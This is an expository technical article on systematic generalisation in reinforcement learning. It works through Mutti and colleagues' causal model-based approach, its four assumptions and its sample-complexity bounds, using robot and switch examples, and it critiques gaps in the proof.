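# Systematic generalisation in reinforcement learning: carrying a learned model to unseen environments and rewards

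## Families of environments and what an agent may face unseen

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Researchers commonly train and test an agent in the same environment, and agents that do well there often fail when it changes slightly. Systematic generalisation is the more ambitious goal of acting nearly optimally, after experience in a few environments, in any other environment of the same family and for any given reward function. *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) sets out the problem in this form and illustrates it with physics. The laws of motion hold everywhere, so an agent that has learned them should not need to learn them again under water or on a planet with different gravity.

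The word "systematic" has an older use in cognitive science. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn applied it to a symmetry in human thought, that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". They argued that neural networks were ill suited to explain this. In *Explainability Through Systematicity*, Queloz (2025) retraces the debate and judges that the challenge has since lost much of its force. This tradition focuses on the recombination of known parts. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) give the example of a child who learns to skip and can then understand "skip backwards". They trained a standard network on a stream of word-combining puzzles, and in its best run 82.4% of its sampled answers followed the rules, compared with 80.7% of people's answers. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation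 in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) apply the same meaning to an agent that has learned to stack blocks and can then build arrangements it has never seen.

Mutti and colleagues use "systematic generalisation" in a different sense. In their problem, a new environment can have its own dynamics and need not be a new arrangement of old pieces. The agent carries over its knowledge of the cause-and-effect relations that hold across the whole family of environments. An agent could pass the block-stacking test and still fail when gravity changes.

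### A robot on two floors

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). For example, suppose a robot moves along a row of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, and starts every attempt in cell 0. Its *state* is the cell it occupies. It has two *actions*, a gentle push and a hard push. The *transition probabilities*, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. On a rubber floor, a gentle push from cell 0 moves the robot one cell with probability 0.9 and leaves it where it was with probability 0.1. A hard push moves it two cells with probability 0.9 and one cell with probability 0.1. On ice, every push from cell 0 moves the robot one cell further than the same push would on rubber. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

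A *reward function* r(s, a) attaches a number between 0 and 1 to each state and action. Say that a charger stands in cell 2, and the robot earns 1 for every step that begins there and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, the *horizon* H. A *policy* π specifies, for each step and state, how likely the agent is to take each action, and its *value* is the expected total reward over an episode:

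V^π = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

With a horizon of 2, only the first push matters, because the robot earns a reward only if it starts its second step at the charger. On rubber, a hard push is worth 0.9 and a gentle push 0. On ice, a hard push is worth 0.1 and a gentle push 0.9. Calculating these values from known transition probabilities, without moving the robot, is called *planning*. Learning is needed when the probabilities are unknown.

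The theory measures how far apart two floors are with the *L1 distance*, the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. After a gentle push from cell 0, the chances of ending in cells 0, 1, 2 and 3 are (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) on rubber and (0, 0.1, 0.9, 0) on ice. The distance is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.8, near the maximum of 2. Some papers use the total variation distance instead, which is half as large.

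An ordinary learner gathers data only by running episodes, so it can study pushes from cell 3 only if it reaches cell 3. Many theorems make learning easier by assuming a *sampling oracle*, a simulator in which the learner can choose any state and action and observe a next state, as though an engineer could set the robot down in any cell. Theory papers call this a "generative model", but it is unrelated to the AI systems that generate text or images. Mutti and colleagues assume a sampling oracle.

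### Three descriptions of a family

The rubber and ice environments belong to a family that may well be infinite, since friction can take any value in between. Members of the family have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. Researchers have described such families in several overlapping ways.

The broadest family is the contextual MDP of Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015). *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* defines it as a set of contexts and a function that assigns an MDP to each context, with the same states and actions in every MDP. Their main example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, gender and location. If the agent can observe the context and there are only a few, it can learn a separate model for each. Hallak and colleagues concentrate on the latent case, where the agent cannot observe the context. Including the context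 in the state would produce a set of disconnected chains, because the context stays fixed throughout a visit, and nothing learned in one chain would carry over to another. In the benchmarks that Kirk and colleagues survey, the context is often just the random seed from which a program builds a game level. In the Procgen suite, for example, the agent trains on 200 fixed seeds and is then tested on the full range of seeds.

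Seeds are arbitrary labels, so level 17 need not resemble level 18. Hidden-parameter MDPs assume more structure. In *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) consider an agent that swings bats of different lengths or drives cars that handle differently. A small set of numbers θ, such as the bat's length and weight, fully determines the dynamics, so the transition probabilities become P(s′ | s, a, θ). The value of θ is drawn at random at the start of a task and stays fixed until the agent switches to another bat, and the agent knows when it has switched. For the robot, θ would be the friction of the floor.

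They tested the idea on a pole balanced on a cart. Their model learned from seven settings of the pole's mass and length, then predicted the motion of poles across 25 combinations, given 50 observed transitions. For changes in the pole's angular velocity, its mean squared error was about a sixth of that of a model that pooled all the data as if they came from one pole, and about a fifteenth of that of a model that used only the 50 new observations. Changing the pole does not change the best policy, since the cart should always move towards the side on which the pole is falling. Environments can therefore differ in their dynamics and still require the same behaviour, whereas the robot has to behave differently on rubber and ice.

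The third description is the latent MDP. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set of M possible MDPs, one of which is selected at random at the start of every episode without the agent knowing which. The paper lists five earlier names for the same model, including "contextual MDP", so readers can't rely on the name alone to know what a paper assumes. Because the state does not reveal the environment, a good policy has to remember what has happened. If the agent knows all M models, it can keep a probability for each. After every step, it multiplies each model's probability by the probability that model gave to the observed outcome, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the robot thinks rubber and ice are equally likely, pushes gently and lands in cell 1. That outcome has a probability of 0.9 on rubber and 0.1 on ice, so the robot's belief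 in rubber rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Memory can help a good deal. Kwon and colleagues cite a result that guarantees the best policy without memory only 1/M of the value that the best policy with memory achieves.

Mutti and colleagues use "latent MDP" in a second sense, for a test environment that is unknown but fixed, and confusing the two senses leads to misread theorems. *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also studies an environment that stays the same for all K episodes of the test, and contrasts it with one that is redrawn each episode. In a fixed environment the robot has to find out only once that it is on ice, whereas if the floor changes every episode, it must find out again each time. Hallak and colleagues point out that in the changing case, the learner's losses relative to an agent that always knows the context therefore grow in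 proportion to the number of episodes, however good the learner becomes.

### New dynamics and new rewards

A *task* pairs one environment with one reward function, and either can be new. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the dynamics but kept the reward the same, so the agent's goal is always to swing the bat. Later versions, including *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs Transferable Model-based RL in a Handful of Trials* (2020) and *Ada-Diffuser* (2026), let the hidden parameters set both the dynamics and the reward. The starting state and the observations can also vary. For the self-driving car that Kirk and colleagues discuss, the destination changes the reward, the road surface changes the transitions, the city changes the starting state, and the time of day changes what the cameras record. The theory of systematic generalisation leaves aside changes in the starting state and the observations,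 and holds the starting distribution fixed.

The agent receives a new reward function in full, but it is not told the new dynamics when those change. If its transition probabilities are right, it only has to plan for the new reward.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied the case where only the reward is new. Their agent first explores a single environment for a number of episodes without any reward. It then loses access to the environment, receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task hard, and must use only its records to compute a policy whose value is within ε of the best. To gather good records, the algorithm sets an artificial reward for being in one particular state at one particular step, runs an existing learning method until it has policies that get there, and repeats this for every state and step.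 It then collects data by running policies picked at random from this collection, estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them. The algorithm can neglect states that are nearly impossible to reach under any policy, because they contribute almost nothing to any policy's value.

With S states and A actions, the exploration takes on the order of S²A/ε² episodes, multiplied by a power of the horizon. Jin and colleagues also proved that the S² is unavoidable. Learning for one reward function known in advance needs only S to the first power, so allowing any reward to be chosen afterwards adds a factor of S. Later algorithms reduced the dependence on the horizon, as *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recounts. The same paper describes an intermediate case, in which only N reward functions are considered and the logarithm of N replaces the extra factor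 of S. Mutti and colleagues regard reward-free learning as similar to a special case of their own problem, in which the family contains only one environment.

### Acting at once, or after practice

How well an agent can do in a new environment depends on whether it may practise there. In the *zero-shot* setting, the agent has no interaction with the test environment before it has to act. Experimental work uses the term more loosely. Kirk and colleagues rule out any training or data from the test environments, but they allow a policy with memory, which can adjust within the one episode on which they score it. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) call their method zero-shot in this sense in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*. Their example is a legged robot that crosses tiles, gravel or ice and infers the surface from its own recent movements.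 Mutti and colleagues are stricter and require the agent to settle on its policy by planning before it takes a step.

With *test-time interaction*, the agent plays K episodes in the new environment and can improve as it goes. The usual measure is *regret*, the total value lost over those episodes compared with the best policy for that environment. On ice, a robot that begins with a hard push loses 0.8 in its first episode. Its regret stays at 0.8 if it then recognises the ice and switches to gentle pushes, but grows by 0.8 every episode if it never switches.

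Ye and colleagues define a standard of success for each of these two situations, assuming the environment is drawn at random from the family. A policy is optimal *in instance* if its value is close to the best possible in the environment the agent meets. It is optimal *in expectation* if its average value over the family is close to the highest average any single policy can achieve.

A policy can be optimal in expectation and still fall well short of the standard in instance, as the robot shows. Suppose rubber and ice are equally likely and the robot must choose its first push without knowing which floor it is on. Always pushing hard earns 0.9 on rubber and 0.1 on ice, an average of 0.5. Always pushing gently averages 0.45, and any mixture falls in between, so pushing hard is optimal in expectation. But the right push earns 0.9 on either floor, so on average the robot falls 0.4 short of the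 standard in instance. More training on the two floors would not help, because the robot already knows everything about them except which one it is on. Ye and colleagues prove this more generally, using families of environments that require opposite actions. In the worst cases, every policy loses at least half of the largest total reward an episode allows.

Optimality in expectation is much easier to reach than optimality in instance. The number of training environments needed grows as 1/ε² times the logarithm of a measure of the policy class's richness, which matches the traditional rate in supervised learning. But supervised learning requires only good average performance, while systematic generalisation requires zero-shot optimality in instance for every reward function. This is possible only if the environments in the family have something substantial in common.

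### Features, causal graphs and Bayesian networks

Mutti and colleagues propose that the environments in a family share a pattern of cause and effect. They describe each state and action by a list of features. A fuller model of the robot might record its position, speed and battery charge, along with the force of the push. A *causal graph* then has an arrow from each current feature to every next-state feature that depends on it. The next position depends on position and speed, the next speed on speed and push, and the next charge on charge and push. A *Bayesian network* adds a table for each next-state feature, listing its probabilities given its *parents*, the features whose arrows point to it. The probability of the whole next state is the product of the relevant entries. If every feature takes ten values, a single table for all of the robot's dynamics would need ten million entries, whereas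 the three small tables need 3,000 in total.

A Bayesian network is not automatically causal. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use the example of rain and a slippery pavement. A network with an arrow from the pavement to the rain can describe the observed statistics accurately, but it wrongly predicts what would happen if someone made the pavement slippery. In an MDP, arrows can run only from the present to the next step, so their direction is known. For the robot, a change from rubber to ice alters the table for the next speed but does not change the arrows.

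## The problem stated formally: one model for every environment and reward

Mutti and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2023, ask how far an agent could get with knowledge of the arrows that every environment shares. Their Definition 1 sets the standard. For every environment M in the family, every reward function r with values between 0 and 1, and every ε > 0, the agent must provide a policy π such that

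V*(M, r) − V^π(M, r) ≤ ε

where V*(M, r) is the highest value that any policy can achieve in M with reward r.

The agent first collects a finite amount of reward-free experience from some of the environments. It then receives r and has to compute π by planning, without knowing M or interacting with it.

Because the agent knows nothing specific to M, its policy can depend on r but not on M. So for each reward function, a single policy must come within ε of the best in every environment. This is stricter than the goal Kirk and colleagues set, which is a good average over the test environments.

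No agent can meet this standard without further assumptions. Imagine an infinite row of rooms, each containing two levers, one of which opens the way to a charger worth a reward of 1. No rule connects the rooms, so an agent that has tried both levers in each of the first thousand has learned nothing about room 1,001. As with rubber and ice, no choice suits both kinds of room, and in one of them the agent earns at most half of the possible reward. It fails even in the first thousand rooms if it isn't told which one it is in. Kirk and colleagues say, without proving it, that for their own problem too it is easy to design families of environments in which generalisation is "entirely impossible" without strong prior knowledge of the new environments.

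Researchers have added the missing structure in different ways. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) aims to generalise from a single training environment. It assumes that quantities such as friction or mass describe each environment, and that any value between two allowed values is also allowed. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) keeps the dynamics identical across environments and varies only the observations, as if different cameras were filming the same robot. Kirk and colleagues point to a third option, the factored MDP, in which each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the current one. They considered it particularly relevant to generalisation and hoped for more work using it. Mutti and colleagues build their shared structure this way.

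### From many graphs to one shared model

Each state has d_S features and each action has d_A features, and every feature has n possible values. X stands for the features of the current state and action, and Y for the features of the next state. For the robot, X consists of position, speed, charge and push, and Y of the next position, speed and charge. Any finite MDP can be written this way, because each state can have its own yes-or-no feature, although such features add no useful structure.

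Every environment has its own causal graph. On a level floor, the robot's graph has six arrows, two into each next-state feature. A hillside adds a seventh, from position to next speed, because some spots are steeper than others. A workshop with a charging plate in one corner instead adds an arrow from position to next charge. The *common graph* G is the intersection of all these graphs, so it contains only the arrows that appear in every environment of the family. For a family made up of the level floor, the hillside and the workshop, G has the original six arrows.

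G also has to be the same at every step of an episode. Delays in a real system could violate this. In *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) study simulated robots whose actions take effect after a delay that changes over time. The next speed may then depend on the current push at one step and on an earlier push at another. Their method learns dependencies that can change and a component that models the delay.

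Mutti and colleagues prove that observational data alone are enough to identify G, because the direction of every arrow is known in advance. Identifying most causal graphs also requires interventions.

They next split the transition probabilities of each environment i into two factors:

P_i(Y | X) = P_G(Y | X) × F_i(Y | X)

P_G is the *shared model*, a Bayesian network whose probability tables condition each feature only on its parents in G. F_i is a multiplier that adjusts the shared probabilities to fit environment i.

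Suppose the robot is at rest and gets a gentle push, and the shared model gives a probability of 0.6 that it will be moving fast at the next step. The true probability is 0.5 on carpet and 0.7 on tiles. The multiplier for "fast" is therefore 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, on carpet and 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, on tiles. For "not fast", it is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 on carpet and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 on tiles. The multipliers are not probabilities and can exceed 1, as long as multiplying them by the shared model's probabilities still gives a valid distribution.

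The split alone assumes almost nothing, because nearly any model could serve as P_G and the multipliers would correct for the difference, however large. Mutti and colleagues need four assumptions to make P_G worth learning, two about the whole family and two about the training environments.

### The four assumptions

*Sparseness* means that every next-state feature has at most Z parents in the common graph. The robot satisfies this with Z = 2. Twenty magnets sliding on a desk would need Z = 20, because each magnet pulls on all the others, so every next position depends on all twenty current ones. If each feature has ten possible values, a table indexed by two parents has 100 rows, and one indexed by twenty has 10²⁰. Any finite graph is sparse for a large enough Z, so the assumption helps only when Z is small.

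An intersection of graphs can be much sparser than the graphs themselves. For MDPs described by features, the main theorem therefore also requires the test environment's dynamics to factor into one table per next-state feature, each with at most 2Z parents. Suppose Z = 2 and a robot's next speed depends on its current speed, the push, its position, the wind and the temperature. These five parents exceed the limit of four, even if the family shares only the first two.

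*λ-sufficiency* limits how far the shared model may be from any environment. The L1 distance between P_G(· | X) and P_i(· | X) must be at most λ for every environment i in the family and every combination X of current features. If carpet and tiles differ only in the way just described, the shared model is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 from each, so λ = 0.2 is enough.

The rubber and ice floors violate the assumption for any λ below 0.9, because the outcomes of a gentle push on them are 1.8 apart and any single model must be at least 0.9 from one of them. Two environments that both lie within λ of the shared model can differ from each other by at most 2λ. At λ = 0, every environment in the family has the same transition probabilities. A small λ therefore requires the environments to be nearly identical, which is a much stronger condition than obeying the same laws.

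Mutti and colleagues restrict λ to values from 0 to 1 and take 1 to mean that there is no shared structure. But L1 distance can be as large as 2. Suppose the shared model splits its probability equally between cells 1 and 2, while an environment splits its probability equally between cells 1 and 3. The distance is 1, yet half of the probability coincides. Their interpretation would be correct for total variation distance, which has a maximum of 1. Some families of environments also need a λ above 1. If the same push sends the robot to cell 0, 1, 2 or 3 with certainty, depending on which of four environments it is in, any shared model is at an L1 distance of at least 1.5 from one of them.

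*Diversity* requires that the M training environments, a finite selection from the family, have exactly the arrows of G in common. For the robot, the hillside and the workshop together are diverse, because each lacks the other's extra arrow. Three hillsides would not be diverse, because all three have an arrow from position to next speed, which the agent would wrongly take for a general rule. Each added environment can only remove arrows from the shared set, so a lack of diversity always leaves the agent with too many arrows.

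Even an infinite family has a finite diverse selection. Each possible arrow missing from G is missing from some environment, and it is enough to select one such environment per arrow. The robot has twelve possible arrows, from four current features to three next-state features. Six are outside G, so at most six environments are needed, but it is difficult to know which ones.

*Evenness* requires the multipliers F_i to average 1 over the training environments for every next-state feature. One carpet and one tiled floor satisfy this, since the multipliers for "fast" (0.83 and 1.17) average 1, as do those for "not fast" (1.25 and 0.75). With one carpet and two tiled floors, the mean for "fast" is about 1.06. An agent that pooled data equally from the three floors would estimate the probability of "fast" as 0.63 instead of 0.6, and more data would not correct the error.

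Mutti and colleagues ran into this problem in a simulation where each environment is a person. The state records the person's weight and academic performance, and the actions set exercise, sleep, study, diet and caffeine. Diet is meant to affect everyone's weight, and caffeine only some people's. They trained on three people whose responses differed at random. As the data grew, the L1 distance between the learned model and the true shared model shrank towards 0.05 instead of 0, because three random deviations do not cancel exactly.

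The simulation also shows a weakness in defining G as an intersection. Any effect, however weak, counts as an arrow, and the program added random noise to every possible influence, including those set to zero in the shared model. Caffeine would therefore have at least a tiny effect on nearly every simulated person's weight, and a literal intersection would keep nearly every arrow. The experiment still recovered the intended graph, probably because its statistical tests detect only dependencies above a certain strength. In practice, the common graph depends partly on the choice of threshold.

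### The same arrows with opposite effects

A shared graph is a much weaker condition than shared probabilities. For example, two carts might each have a steering lever. In the first cart, moving the lever left turns the cart left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and moving it right does the reverse. The second cart's cables are crossed, so its probabilities are swapped. Both carts' graphs contain an arrow from the lever to the next heading, and so does the common graph. But when the agent averages the two carts' probabilities, the probability of turning left is 0.5 wherever the lever is, so the lever has no effect in the shared model.

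This family satisfies all four assumptions. The heading has one parent, the two graphs are identical, and the multipliers (1.8 and 0.2) average 1. The shared model is at a distance of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 from each cart, within the permitted range for λ. But an agent planning with it would have no reason to prefer either lever position, while a driver who knew which cart it was could steer correctly nine times out of ten. So sparseness, diversity and evenness can hold even when the shared model is useless for control, and only a small λ rules this out.

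The example of planets with different gravity supports a common graph but not a small λ. A dropped stone falls much further in a second on Jupiter than on the Moon, so no single table of probabilities closely matches both.

An agent can also infer the wrong graph from pooled data. Saeed, Panigrahi and Uhler (2020), in *Causal Structure Discovery from Distributions Arising from Mixtures of DAGs*, studied unlabelled samples from several causal models, such as gene measurements from patients with unrecorded subtypes of a disease. In general, no single causal graph faithfully represents such a mixture. They proved that, under certain conditions, a standard discovery method recovers a kind of union of the separate graphs. Systematic generalisation needs their intersection, so Mutti and colleagues estimate a graph for each training environment before pooling data to estimate probabilities.

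Other work on causality often assumes a shared graph and lets some of the probabilities change freely. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) keeps the parents of every variable fixed across environments, but their effect may vary. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, give a medical example of the same setup. A hospital network in a large city has measured the effect of a respiratory therapy, and doctors want to know its effect in a rural region where the age distribution and air quality are different. The two places share a causal graph and differ in a known set of mechanisms. Existing theory can sometimes supply an exact formula for the rural effect, but the formula contains quantities that someone has to measure there. Likewise, knowing that ice changes only the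 table for speed is not enough to work out how far a push will carry the robot.

A little data from the new environment can supply the missing numbers. *AdaRL* (2021) divides a learned model into a part that all environments share and a part specific to each, then estimates the specific part from a few observations in the new environment. Definition 1 does not allow those observations, so the agent cannot find F_i for its environment. It plans with P_G alone, and λ limits how much this leaves out. Felekis and colleagues also consider the case without any data from the new population. They assume a limit on how far the unseen mechanisms can shift and compute a range that contains the true effect for every population within that limit, so their result also depends on how good the assumed limit is.

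### What an agent could check from its own data

Kaddour and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind causal methods often can't be tested with the available data, and sometimes can't be tested with any data. The four assumptions here differ in how testable they are.

An agent can use its training environments to confirm that G is sparse. The arrows common to those environments include every arrow of G and possibly some extra ones. If these arrows give no next-state feature more than Z parents, then no next-state feature has more than Z parents in G, barring errors in the statistical tests. The agent cannot check the further condition on the test environment, because it has never seen it.

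The agent can also partly test evenness. Evenness means that averaging the probabilities for a next-state feature over the training environments gives the shared model's table for that feature, so the average must depend only on the feature's parents in G. If the average next speed still varies with position, and position is not one of speed's parents in G, the training set is uneven whatever the shared model is. If the average passes this test for every feature, the agent can adopt it as the shared model, and evenness holds by construction. The agent still won't know whether this model is close to the environments it has not seen.

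That depends on λ, and training data provide only a lower bound on it. If two training environments are 0.4 apart at some state and action, λ is at least 0.2, which may be enough to show that λ is too large for the agent's purposes. The agent cannot establish that λ is small, because no finite sample provides an upper bound and a single unseen environment could be much further away.

The agent cannot confirm diversity either. If it trains in 100 environments drawn at random from the family and finds the same arrow in all of them, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of environments lack that arrow. This would be good evidence if the model only had to work well on average, but Definition 1 covers every environment, including any that lack the arrow. Mutti and colleagues assume that the training environments are diverse and even "by design", so the agent does not have to verify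 either condition. This assumption requires a designer who already knows a good deal about the family, and they leave the question of how an agent could choose such environments for itself to future work.

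## An algorithm that learns the shared model, and its guarantee

If the four assumptions hold, an agent can learn the shared model from its training environments and plan with it in any environment in the family. Mutti and colleagues give an algorithm for this and bound the number of samples it needs. The algorithm has a sampling oracle for each of the M training environments and uses no reward until the last step.

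### From samples to a policy

Suppose the robot's position, speed, charge and push each have ten possible values, and the robot trains on the hillside and in the workshop. The algorithm starts with the hillside. For each sample it picks the four current values at random, with every combination equally likely, and the oracle returns a next position, speed and charge. The algorithm uses the same batch of samples for twelve tests, one for each pair of a current feature and a next-state feature. The test for push and next speed, for example, checks whether different pushes tend to lead to different next speeds. If they do, the algorithm draws an arrow from push to next speed.

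It then does the same in the workshop. Each graph should have seven arrows, the six common ones and one specific to that environment. The algorithm keeps only the arrows that appear in both graphs.

The algorithm next estimates the probability tables. In the common graph every next-state feature has two parents, so each table has 100 rows. To fill in a row, the algorithm fixes the two parents at that row's values, picks a training environment and the other features at random, and counts the outcomes. In the earlier example with carpet and tiles, 1,000 draws for a robot at rest that gets a gentle push would include about 500 on each floor. About 250 of the carpet draws and 350 of the tile draws would end in "fast", so its estimated probability would be 0.6. Multiplying the relevant entries of the three tables gives the probability of a whole next state.

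Finally, a planner uses the finished model and a reward function to compute the best policy in that model. Mutti and colleagues assume that the planner is exact, and they count only samples, not computing time.

The tests show that two features are linked, and time order shows which one affects the other, so Mutti and colleagues could conclude that "purely observational data" are enough to identify the common graph. This also requires that no hidden factor influences both the actions and their results. Suppose the records come from a human driver who pushes hard only where the floor looks sticky, and stickiness is not among the recorded features. Hard pushes will then look weaker than they are. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that transition probabilities in an MDP can differ between watching and acting, and that an agent cannot tell from the Markov property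 which kind of data it has. The algorithm avoids the problem by setting the state and action at random, which amounts to an experiment. Random settings also keep the current features independent of one another. If the robot pushed hard only when its battery was full, charge would appear to affect the next speed, and a test on that pair alone would add a false arrow.

### Three sources of error

The learned model can differ from the true shared model for three reasons. The table entries are estimates from a finite number of samples. The tests may return the wrong graph. And even tests that work perfectly miss arrows whose effect is too weak to detect. The proof adds these up:

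error of the model ≤ error in the tables + error from a wrong graph + error from missing weak arrows

and limits each part to ε/3, where ε is the L1 error allowed for the whole model.

The weak arrows determine how sensitive the tests must be. The common graph has at most d_S·Z arrows, since each of the d_S next-state features has at most Z parents. Mutti and colleagues argue that leaving out an arrow weaker than a threshold τ adds at most τ to the error, so setting τ = ε/(3·d_S·Z) keeps the total error from omitted arrows to at most ε/3. For the robot, τ is ε/18. They measure an arrow's strength by the L1 distance between the joint distribution of the two features and the nearest distribution in which the features are independent.

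With this threshold, each environment needs on the order of n/τ² samples, times a logarithmic factor that accounts for the number of tests, because all of them must succeed. When they do, the second part of the error is zero.

The test is reliable for pairs that are independent or clearly dependent, but may go either way when the dependence is real but weaker than the threshold τ. Mutti and colleagues nevertheless state that the algorithm recovers exactly the arrows above the threshold. They adapted their analysis from Wadhwa and Dong (2021), who explicitly assume in *On the Sample Complexity of Causal Discovery* that no such intermediate pairs exist. The gap seems harmless, because a weak arrow that the test happens to keep is still real, and including it does not make the model less accurate.

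The tables need far more data than the graph. The proof requires every row to be accurate to within ε/(d_S·n^Z), so that the errors of all the rows in a table add up to no more than ε/d_S. Each of the d_S·n^Z rows needs about n samples divided by the square of its permitted error, for a total of d_S³·n^(3Z+1)/ε² samples. For the robot, constants and logarithms aside, the tables need 270 million/ε² samples and the tests only 360/ε² per environment.

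This requirement is stricter than necessary. Predicting a next state uses only one row from each table, so an error of ε/d_S per row would keep the model within ε for every state and action. By the same calculation, the robot's tables would need 27,000/ε² samples, 10,000 times fewer.

### The full guarantee

A small error in the model can grow over an episode. Mutti and colleagues show that an L1 error of ε′ in the learned model can lower the policy's value by up to 2H³·n^(Z+1)·ε′. To keep this loss below ε, the model's error has to be smaller than ε by a factor of 2H³·n^(Z+1). The number of samples rises with the square of that factor, and so with the sixth power of the horizon H.

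The table below gives the results without constants and logarithms. The tabular column is for MDPs without useful features, in which every state and action has its own yes-or-no feature.

| What the algorithm learns | Meaning of ε | Samples, with features | Samples, tabular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of one environment | Weakest dependence to detect | n/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Probability tables for a known graph | L1 error of the model | d_S³·n^(3Z+1)/ε² | S²·4^Z/ε² |
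| Policy for any environment and reward | Value lost, beyond a residual | M·H⁶·d_S³·Z²·n^(5Z+3)/ε² | M·H⁶·S⁴·A²·Z²·4^Z/ε² |

With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's value falls short of the best possible by at most ε plus a residual that depends on λ and that no amount of training data removes. Mutti and colleagues call this a "partially positive answer" to whether an efficient algorithm for systematic generalisation exists.

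The paper describes the number of samples as polynomial, which is true for a fixed Z, but Z appears in the exponent. Its summary of the tabular result leaves out the factor 4^Z, which its proof includes. The omission matters because Z counts yes-or-no features in the tabular case, and if any state can follow any other, Z grows with the number of states and actions.

The bounds are also far too loose to be practical estimates. With two training environments, a horizon of 10 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the bound for the robot is about 2 × 10²³ samples, though the robot has only 10,000 combinations of state and action. Part of the excess comes from a final step, where Mutti and colleagues multiply the number of samples needed for the tests by the number needed for the tables, although adding them would be enough. This makes the robot's bound about eight times larger.

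### Compared with learning every environment separately

A family with a finite number U of environments allows a simpler approach, which is to explore each one separately without a reward. Mutti and colleagues cite a lower bound for this of order U·H³S²A/ε² samples. Their own tabular bound, with the Z factors left out, is M·H⁶S⁴A²/ε². The second is smaller than the first only if

U > M·H³·S²·A

For a horizon of 10, three states and two actions, the right-hand side is 18,000·M. With two training environments, the family would need more than 36,000 members for the shared model's bound to be lower. Restoring the Z factors for Z = 2 multiplies the threshold by 64.

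This calculation compares an upper bound for the shared model, a number of samples that is certainly enough, with a lower bound for separate learning, a number that is certainly necessary. The true crossover could therefore come much earlier. Comparing two upper bounds gives a very different result. Jin and colleagues prove that their exploration algorithm needs at most on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, or H⁶S²A/ε² steps, when ε is small. The shared model's bound is lower than this once U exceeds S²·A·M, which is only 18·M.

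The lower bound also assumes a different kind of learner, one that explores by episodes instead of using a sampling oracle. Jin and colleagues proved that such an agent needs on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes, and multiplying by the H steps in an episode gives the H³ that Mutti and colleagues cite. The proof uses an environment shaped like a branching tree. The agent knows how to reach each state in the second-to-last layer but not the probabilities of moving from there to the end states, so only one step in each episode is informative. A learner with a sampling oracle could sample that step directly, so for that learner the construction gives only H². This would raise the first threshold from 18,000·M to 180,000·M. The theorem also requires the number of states and the horizon to exceed certain constants, so an example with three states can only illustrate the formulas.

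The two approaches also solve different problems. An agent that has explored all U environments has an accurate model of each, but under Definition 1 it is not told which one it is in. A robot with perfect models of rubber and ice, for example, still has to guess its first push. Separate learning therefore avoids the residual error only if the agent is told its environment at the start of the test. If the family is infinite, no agent can explore every member, so some form of sharing is the only option.

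### A light with two switches

The tests check one current feature at a time, which leads to an error in the proof. For example, suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up, a relation called "exclusive or" (XOR). A robot's action sets both switches, and its state records whether the light is on.

The algorithm samples the switch positions uniformly. When the first switch is up, the second is up half the time, so the light comes on half the time. The same is true when the first switch is down. Each switch on its own therefore looks independent of the light. The algorithm misses both arrows however many samples it draws, and the learned model gives the light a 0.5 probability of being on whatever the robot does.

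All four assumptions hold in this example. If every building has the same wiring, λ is zero, each feature has at most two parents, and a single training building is both diverse and even. The theorem therefore guarantees a policy within ε of the best for any reward. Suppose the robot earns 0.9 for each step that begins with the light on and 0.1 for each step in which it sets both switches up. In the learned model, the switches don't affect the light, so the best plan is to set both up at every step. The light stays off and the robot earns 0.1 per step, when it could have earned about 0.9.

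The faulty step bounds the error from missing weak arrows. Mutti and colleagues call an arrow weak if its feature, on its own, gives little information about the outcome. They then assume that the feature gives equally little information when the other features are known. But once the position of the second switch is known, the first determines the light completely. The actual L1 error is 1, while their bound is 2τ, which they can make as small as they like.

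An assumption called *faithfulness* would exclude the example. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) defines faithfulness to mean that every independence in the data comes from a separation in the causal graph, so two features with an arrow between them can never look independent. The paper's example of a violation is a noisy version of the two switches. Wadhwa and Dong define the assumption formally, but Mutti and colleagues, who build on their results, do not state it in their paper or its appendix. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, calls for "clearly stated and justified" assumptions about causal graphs in deployed systems.

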